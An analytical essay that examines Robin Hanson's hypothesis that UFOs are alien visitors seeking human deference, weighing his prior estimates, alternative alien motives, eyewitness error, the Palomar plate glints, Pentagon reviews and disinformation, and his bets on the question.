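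Selection can domesticate animals without any struggle for rank. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes from fur farms, breeding only the tamest in each generation. The experimenters didn't train the foxes to follow a leader, but within several generations some of the pups were wagging their tails at people and seeking their company.

The domestication Hanson describes is closer to winning the loyalty of animals that are already tame, because his aliens don't feed us, confine us or choose who has children. The history of farm animals therefore gives little support to the plan he attributes to the aliens.

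Research on human status is more relevant, but it raises a different problem. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguish dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which people grant freely to someone whose skills they admire. Hierarchies among other animals are mostly based on dominance. Hanson says that if the visitors acted with more hostility, we might see them as "a powerful enemy pack" instead of the top dog in our own, so they need prestige rather than dominance.

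Henrich and Gil-White argue that people defer to skilled individuals largely to stay close and learn from them, but Hanson's aliens make sure that we can't learn anything. Hanson points out that people also revere gods and distant monarchs whose skills they will never acquire. But priests and officials told ancient people at length what those gods and monarchs required, and often punished anyone who disobeyed. Hanson expects people to obey the aliens in a similar way without instructions or, for now, punishment.

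### Are there better ways to impress us?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, thinks aliens who wanted status would have much better strategies than "generating disreputable UFO stories". If they wanted to change our opinions and had no rule against interfering, they could rewrite our brains. If they wanted to watch us, they could use robots the size of bacteria.

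Magnus Vinding replies that Hanson's aliens want to make their superiority known gradually, without causing too much panic, dislike or hostility, rather than gain as much status as possible. This answers the suggestion about rewriting brains, which would hardly count as voluntary compliance, but it doesn't address the word "disreputable". In *UFOs and Status*, Hanson observes that cultural elites regard UFO fans as very low status, and that many people who see something odd at work keep quiet to protect their reputations. So far the displays have mostly lowered the standing of people who take them seriously, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on prestige.

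Hanson's readers have proposed more direct methods. The aliens could park a mothership over New York, or push huge asteroids toward Earth and turn them aside at the last second. Hanson can reasonably answer that both would look like threats. Another reader's idea, a big sign on Mars asking us never to leave the solar system, is harder to dismiss. The aliens could put it up and say nothing more, so it would reveal little beyond the rule Hanson expects us to work out anyway. He could reply that people resent an order more than a custom they have adopted themselves. But if we misunderstood a hint, the aliens could end up exterminating us, and aliens who would rather not kill us should accept some resentment to avoid that.

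The plan also doesn't seem to have worked. After decades of sightings, people still don't generally agree that the visitors exist, and Hanson's gods scenario begins only once they do. He could answer that a few decades are nothing to a civilization that has waited millions of years. In *Our Alien Stalkers*, which appears in *Our Future*, he says that most people who believe some UFOs are aliens seem to trust the aliens more than their local authorities. That may be true, but people who already distrust the authorities are probably more likely to believe in alien UFOs.

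Official secrecy would make the failure stranger. One reader of a 2025 post pointed out that if governments have been hiding alien activity, the aliens have let a few officials block a message meant for all of humanity. The aliens could easily put on a display too public to conceal.

### Other reasons to be half-hidden

Tyler Cowen's essay *If UFOs are alien beings, are they just doing mood affiliation* (2021) offers a much simpler explanation. He imagines cheap, uncrewed probes with very general instructions, such as seeking out major power sources and fast-moving objects, sending information home, and fleeing if approached. The information would take so long to arrive that the senders would hardly benefit, so their goals might be vague. Cowen compares the project to storing seeds in the Arctic, which people do without expecting much in return. By "mood affiliation" he means choosing views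 because they match an attitude one already holds. In this case, the aliens would send probes mainly because recording other worlds feels worthwhile to them. He adds that UFOs probably aren't alien.

Hanson replied that a probe able to reach Earth could carry a whole artificial mind, or millions of them, with little extra effort, so there would be no point in sending something stupid. He also asked how a civilization could have so much slack, meaning resources it can waste without suffering for it. But the decaying alien government in his own hypothesis has plenty of slack. Cowen suggested that probes are everywhere and should come from several civilizations. Hanson's better objection is that Cowen then has to explain why none of those civilizations has visibly changed the galaxy.

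*The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (Lane, 2025) starts from two goals that almost any civilization would share, self-preservation and acquiring resources. Information serves both, because a civilization would want to know whether its neighbors might become dangerous and could also learn from their biology, technology and art. It would therefore watch a young civilization secretly as long as the information was worth more than the risk, and destroy that civilization only when it became a threat. The watchers would stay hidden because, if we knew about them, we might interfere with them or copy their technology, and our culture would change in ways that made it less informative.

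Lane accepts that such spies couldn't always stay hidden, since they might have to attract attention to test our defenses, for example. A manuscript version of the paper, *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis*, adds that it may be hard to take biological samples without being noticed. It also points out that self-copying probes would need no further effort from home once launched, so the senders wouldn't have to keep the same motives for millions of years. That is an advantage over Hanson's government, which has to enforce one rule throughout. But frequent sightings would be a sign of failure for a spy, whereas Hanson's visitors intend to be seen.

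Vinding suggests several more motives that don't require the aliens to care about their rank. The visitors might be testing our reactions, or getting us used to their presence, as researchers do with wild primates. They might also step in to prevent a nuclear war that would cut short what they could learn from us.

### The dispute over 10 percent

In the fourth step of his prior, Hanson gives waiting aliens at least a 10 percent chance of behaving as UFOs seem to. When readers objected that partly hiding seemed a bad plan for any purpose, he answered that human societies fight wars and stop having children, and that individuals often act in ways that look senseless until you consider what they are signaling. If human behavior is this hard to explain, he argued, we shouldn't be confident about what aliens would do.

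One commenter replied that ignorance should lower the estimate. If you know nothing about a yes-or-no question, you might start near 50 percent. But if aliens could behave in a thousand ways and you have no idea which they prefer, each would start at only about 0.1 percent. Inventing a reason for one of them doesn't make it much more likely.

Who is right depends on how narrowly one describes the behavior. If the only options are hidden, half-hidden and open, 10 percent for half-hidden is not excessive, and the variety of motives that Vinding and Lane propose helps support it. The number should be far smaller for silent geometric shapes that accelerate violently, deflect attacks and never communicate. Hanson may use the broad description to defend his 10 percent, but then he can't treat the finer details as predictions of the hypothesis and must give them their own probability when he weighs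 the reports.

Even the broad version is uncertain, because aliens who wanted only to enforce a rule could wait unseen until someone was about to break it. If 1 percent of them would choose to be half-seen, and the other three steps stay at 10 percent, the prior falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Adding other motives could raise the prior again, but each motive that explains the sightings equally well also makes the sightings weaker evidence that the visitors want our deference.

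## The evidence of the UFO reports

The UFO reports would need to have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to raise Hanson's hypothesis to even odds if its prior probability is 1 in 1,000, or about 10,000 if its prior is 1 in 10,000. Raising it to 90 percent would require a ratio nine times as large.

The hypothesis already includes aliens that behave as UFOs seem to, so if it is true, we should almost certainly have something like the sightings we have. How much the reports raise its odds therefore depends on how probable those sightings would be without alien craft. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the reports raise Hanson's higher prior to even odds. If it was 1 in 2, they only double the odds, to about 1 in 500.

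### Hanson's changing verdicts

Hanson first gave a verdict in May 2021, after months of reading about the hardest cases. He says that in these cases, several sober people often report the same clear and dramatic sight in good viewing conditions. Many describe a solid-looking object with astonishing speed and acceleration but no visible means of propulsion.

Hanson rejected honest mistakes, because sane people don't misread something ordinary that badly. He also rejected secret technology, because the reported abilities go far beyond anything a government could have built, and witnesses have been describing them for over half a century. He couldn't believe that thousands of unconnected pranksters had played the same joke around the world and almost never boasted about it. He found a centrally organized hoax more plausible, because spy agencies have run large disinformation campaigns that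 lasted for years. He couldn't decide between such a hoax and aliens.

Few people shared this view. Hanson had just polled his Twitter followers on what explained the ten hardest cases. He had worded one option badly, but he guessed that in a corrected poll 57 percent would have chosen mistakes, about 23 percent secret government technology, and about 10 percent each hoaxes and aliens. Some of the hoax and alien votes would have been for scattered pranksters or stranger visitors, so he estimated that his two leading explanations had only about 10 percent support combined.

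About a year later, in *UFOs as US PsychOp*, Hanson leaned toward the hoax explanation. He imagined that some part of the US government had been paying people to lie about UFOs since the 1940s and faking evidence to fool others. Once the stories were famous, most later sightings could be ordinary mistakes. The aim would have been to make enemies unsure what America, or some hidden power, might do if they started a nuclear war. Hanson gave this scenario a prior of about 1 percent and judged it the most likely explanation after weighing the evidence.

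If a hoax has a prior probability of 1 percent, it is ten times as likely as aliens before we consider the sightings, or a hundred times as likely if we use the lower figure for aliens. The sightings can't easily reduce that ratio, since a good hoax would produce the same reports.

By April 2023, in *My Awkward Inference*, Hanson had changed his view again and gave more weight to the possibility that people had seen real devices. He counted over 100,000 reported sightings since 1940 and called roughly 5 percent of them "strong", because they had many witnesses, reliable witnesses or physical evidence. He guessed that at least a thousand of these were also dramatic. He changed his view because the Soviet Union had many such cases too, which troubled him. He couldn't believe that American agents had staged them there, or that each superpower had run a huge hoax against the other.

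The Soviet reports are good evidence against an American hoax, but not against honest mistakes, since Soviet citizens saw the same planets and had secret rocket launches of their own to misread. The reports favor aliens only if we have already ruled out such mistakes. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, complains that Hanson rules them out without any argument. In the 2023 post, Hanson says only that most such errors would be closer to "gross incompetence" than to "oops", and tells anyone who has looked and disagrees to pay more attention. Thorstad is right about that post, but Hanson had argued against mistakes in 2021 on the grounds that sober witnesses agree with each other.

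### How wrong can many witnesses be?

The FBI received over 5,000 reports of mysterious drones in New Jersey, beginning on 18 November 2024. Frohlich, Christov-Moore and Reggente note in *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings* (2025) that investigators have confirmed very few drones. Federal agencies concluded that many of the objects were ordinary aircraft, and some witnesses had pointed lasers at passenger jets.

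Frohlich and his coauthors think healthy, honest people make such errors because a light in the sky has no background to show its size or distance, so the brain fills in what it expects. A drone, an airliner and Jupiter can all look like the same bright point. Their photographs show an airliner about 50 kilometers away that a witness might place above the town. Their article is an editorial and doesn't test this plausible mechanism, but the New Jersey sightings alone show that many people can be wrong at once.

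Hanson could reply that vague lights are not the cases hardest to explain away. A satellite that broke up over Hawaii is a better test, because people described a structure. According to *REENTRY FIREBALL SWARMS AS UFOs* (2021), witnesses posted dozens of videos within hours, and most of those who posted saw a solid hull with lights, although a sizable minority saw separate lights. The lights were pieces of burning debris with no hull connecting them, so many sober people can agree that they saw a solid craft when there was none.

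Instrument recordings are useful but can mislead. In a well-known 2015 video, a round object seems to race past a Navy jet. Government investigators later found that the camera angle and the jet's motion had made the object look much faster than it was.

A 2004 case is harder for skeptics to explain. Radar on a US Navy cruiser picked up an object, pilots sent to investigate said they saw it, and a few hours later another crew filmed something in infrared. If it was the same object each time, a simple misperception won't explain the reports. But the pilots knew they were looking for something strange, and the film may show a different object.

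### Why a thousand reports don't multiply

If each report were only twice as probable given aliens as given any other explanation, ten independent reports would together favor aliens by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about even odds. A thousand such reports would make the case overwhelming.

The multiplication fails if the reports share a cause. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that ordinary errors routinely produce stories like these. Then the chance of getting the whole collection without aliens is about 10 percent. The chance of getting it with aliens can't exceed 100 percent, so the ratio of the two can't exceed about 10, however many reports there are. To reach a ratio of 1,000, you would have to be 99.9 percent sure that ordinary errors don't routinely produce such stories.

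Hanson's thousand cases were selected as the most impressive of more than 100,000, so ordinary causes would need to produce a case that convincing only about once in every hundred reports. Witnesses also hear about each other's sightings. Frohlich and colleagues mapped 154,486 reports. The largest numbers came from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and fewer than 0.1 percent were dated before 1950. Some of this pattern must arise because an American organization collected the reports, but we would also expect it if people learn from their culture what a strange light might be.

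### The missing photographs

Nearly everyone now carries a good camera, yet UFO images are still mostly blurry. Hanson's readers compare this with Bigfoot, which was easier to believe in when few hikers could film it. One reader pointed out that crowds used to report seeing UFOs close enough to make out their features, and that these reports stopped once any crowd was sure to include someone with a phone.

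Hanson answered that phones have supplied plenty of new evidence and cited an article with a table of UFO photographs by decade. A reader replied that the figures looked like guesses and that the same article described the sharpness of the photographs as "relatively static" despite better cameras.

Another reader suggested that aliens might follow our technology and keep farther away as cameras improve. Hanson's hypothesis needs something like this, since his aliens want us to glimpse them without learning much. But we would also expect blurry pictures if the sightings were mistakes, because a balloon in a sharp picture is soon identified and no longer counts as a UFO. The blur is therefore not evidence for Hanson's aliens over mistakes, but it is strong evidence against aliens who don't care whether they are filmed.

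Hanson treats silent flight at very high speed as a sign of amazing technology. A solid object moving that fast should heat the air and cause a sonic boom, and a reader of his late 2025 post argued that UFOs that do neither are behaving like images. An advanced civilization might have found a way to prevent both effects, but we already know that cameras and eyes produce false images.

### Flashes before Sputnik

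In *Pre-Sputnik Earth-Orbit Glints*, Hanson (2025) reported what he called the strongest evidence so far that some UFOs are aliens. It comes from photographs of the northern sky that astronomers took at Mount Palomar between 1949 and 1958. They usually photographed each region twice in a row, on a red-sensitive plate and then a blue-sensitive one. Researchers from the VASCO project later searched digital copies for points of light that appear on the red plate but not the blue one, and that no later telescope has detected. One of their datasets contains 106,339 of these points.

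These points might be flaws in the plates, so the researchers used Earth's shadow as a test. A shiny object in orbit can't reflect sunlight while it is in the shadow, but flaws should be as common there as elsewhere. The researchers expected 1,223 of the points to fall in the shadow at the height where communications satellites now orbit, but found only 349. Hanson concludes that at least two thirds of the points were sunlight flashing off flat objects, at a time when humans had not yet launched any satellites. The points were also 45 percent more likely to appear within a day of a nuclear test, and were more numerous on dates with more UFO reports.

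If this holds up, it is better evidence than more eyewitness stories, because it doesn't depend on what witnesses expected to see. But *Transients in the Palomar Observatory Sky Survey*, a discussion on the skeptical forum Metabunk, points out that the analysis does not confirm individual flashes on the original plates. Defenders of the work quoted in the Washington Examiner answer that flaws alone wouldn't line up with nuclear tests.

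One of Hanson's readers suggested that some unknown source may account for all the flashes, because their estimated rate is about a fifth of what all our satellites and debris produce today, which seems far too high for alien visitors. Hanson accepts that the researchers could have made a big mistake. He also says the surfaces don't match the saucers and "tic-tacs" that people describe. They also don't fit his theory of the aliens' motives, because flashes that nobody noticed for decades could hardly have impressed us.

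### What the official reviews add

The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) has investigated UFO reports since 2022. Its historical review found no sign of alien life in decades of sightings (Tucker, 2024, *Pentagon report*, Associated Press). AARO's first director, Sean Kirkpatrick, has said that 2 to 5 percent of reports are truly anomalous. That is close to Hanson's 5 percent, but Kirkpatrick expects them to have earthly explanations.

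AARO's next annual report, published in July 2026, covers the year to May 2025. According to The Black Vault's *AARO Releases FY2025 UAP Report Months After Statutory Deadline* (2026), the office received 319 reports and found ordinary explanations for 370, some of them older. It shelved most of the rest for lack of data and kept nine for further study. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the office is also investigating about 100 objects that the Navy recorded in the air and water off Virginia.

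MeriTalk reports that AARO used new three-dimensional modeling to attribute 238 of the 370 resolved cases, nearly two thirds, to sunlight reflecting off satellites. Similar tools may explain some of the cases that are still unresolved. However, the satellite cases were mostly sightings by civilian pilots, not the famous cases that persuaded Hanson.

In May 2026 the Pentagon also began releasing old UFO files, and it published the eighth batch on 20 November. According to OPB's *UFO files spanning decades are released by Defense Department* (2026), a document in the first batch records Swedish intelligence officers telling Americans that the objects showed a skill beyond any known culture on Earth. The eighth batch includes a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings, 250 of them that July, according to Richardson's *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*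 (2026).

These papers show that some officials were sincerely puzzled, but that is not evidence of alien technology. Their puzzlement counts slightly against both kinds of official deception, since a government that was faking UFOs, or already had one, would have had to hide this from its own analysts. Hanson accepts that implication, and supposes that a hoax could have stayed hidden even from the top levels of government.

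AARO belongs to the department that Hanson suspects of lying, so its denials are weaker evidence than its detailed explanations of specific cases. As of August 2026, the office said it had found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial technology (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*), but hundreds of cases remained unresolved.

### The Pentagon's real deceptions

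In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal published *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology*, which gave Hanson's hoax theory some support. In the 1980s, an Air Force colonel gave the owner of a bar near Area 51 doctored photographs of flying saucers. The colonel admitted in 2023 that he had done this to protect secret work on stealth fighters. For decades, some new commanders of the Air Force's most secret programs were also falsely told in their induction briefings that they were joining an effort to copy an alien craft. Hundreds of people heard this story, and many never learned that it was false.

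The Journal also describes a case that seems to connect UFOs with nuclear weapons. In 1967, guards at a missile base in Montana reported a glowing oval over the gate, and ten missiles stopped working. Kirkpatrick's team concluded that the Air Force, without telling the crew, had been testing a device that imitates the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Some of the newspaper's readers doubted that guards could have missed a large test rig being set up over the site.

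The findings make official deception more believable, and they explain how insiders could sincerely testify about alien programs. But they are far from establishing the hoax Hanson describes. Nobody has shown that the military staged the sightings with many witnesses, let alone the Soviet ones, and investigators had not settled whether local officers or a central program had spread the disinformation. Parts of the account also lack documents. The Pentagon said it could find no records of briefings on the false alien program, known as Yankee Blue. In December 2025, The Black Vault reported in *Pentagon Reopens Search for Alleged “Yankee Blue” Memo After Initial Denial* that the Pentagon was looking again for the memo that supposedly ended the practice.

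On whether a UFO conspiracy could keep so big a secret, Hanson noted in *UFOs as US PsychOp* that the US government hid its false pretext for the Vietnam War for 41 years, and that Coca-Cola has guarded its recipe for 130. Readers of his later post replied that everyone knows Coke has a recipe, while a UFO conspiracy would have to hide its own existence, and that an interesting secret is harder to keep than a boring one. Hanson answered that a secret nobody suspects is safer, because the curious don't know where to look. That doesn't help much here, since people have suspected a UFO cover-up for decades.

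### Too few boxes

One reader objected to Hanson's 2025 estimates, which put error alone below 20 percent and official deception at about two thirds. The reader said Hanson had lumped many ordinary causes into one category with a low probability and split the rest between two extraordinary explanations, real alien craft and a 75-year conspiracy to make people believe in them. This is a serious problem, because a single colonel with doctored photographs would make "all mistakes" false without any such conspiracy. Most sightings could be errors, with scattered hoaxes, secret aircraft and a few local cover stories accounting for the rest. Hanson's estimates seem to give that mixture very little probability.

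A critic writing in November 2025 blamed this on "tool bias", the habit of favoring explanations that suit one's own skills. When the data are poor, an economist may prefer theories about strategy and coordination to theories about faulty cameras and disorganized offices. Hanson admitted something close to this in 2021, when he wrote that he tries to choose neglected topics that fit his expertise. Such a bias would be a reason to check his reasoning, but it wouldn't show that he is wrong. The critic also says that Hanson treats related sensor readings as if they were independent.

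In *Which beliefs are considered acceptable and which are not?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) finds Hanson's arguments "absolutely ridiculous". He compares alien UFOs to unicorns, which could exist in some imaginable world but have left no fossils. He is more interested in why the belief has become respectable, and thinks prominent journalists and pundits have legitimized it without improving the evidence. He notes that roughly 30 percent of Americans believe in ghosts, but a pundit still can't discuss them in the same way.

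Hanson describes the opposite pressure in *Meta-Comments On UFO Talk*, where he says most intellectuals consider UFOs "beyond the pale". He thinks their disdain could keep good evidence from changing the consensus for decades. Both men may be right about different groups of people, but neither account changes how likely the sightings would be if there were no aliens.

### What the bets reveal

Hanson bet Bryan Caplan $10 against $10,000 in 2021, and he wins only if Caplan becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth. If either man dies before then, the bet ends and Caplan's side keeps the money. Caplan explained on Econlib that he would ideally like to see an alien himself, but would settle for technology he can't imagine humans making, or for long, high-quality video that several high-status news outlets confirm.

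The break-even chance of 1 in 1,000 is the chance that Caplan becomes convinced, not the chance that aliens are here. The aliens Hanson describes might stay at the edge of our vision for another century. If real visitors had only a 1 in 10 chance of convincing Caplan in time, the bet would be fair only if Hanson thought there was about a 1 percent chance that they exist. But he risked only $10, and one reader said Hanson would have to put up at least $500 to seem serious.

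In the comments, another economist, Scott Sumner, put the chance that intelligent aliens are visiting Earth at 1 in 100, but the chance that the UFOs people see are their spacecraft at only 1 in 1,000. On those numbers, if aliens are visiting, they have probably gone unnoticed, and the sightings are probably of something else.

In June 2023, a user of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, challenged others to bet on UFOs or "shut up". One member who had put the chance of aliens below 10 percent considered why they wouldn't take the bet and decided that their estimate had been overconfident. But refusing a bet doesn't always show what someone believes, because they might also distrust a stranger to pay or not want to tie up money for years. Caplan and Hanson are best friends, so they had less reason to worry about payment.
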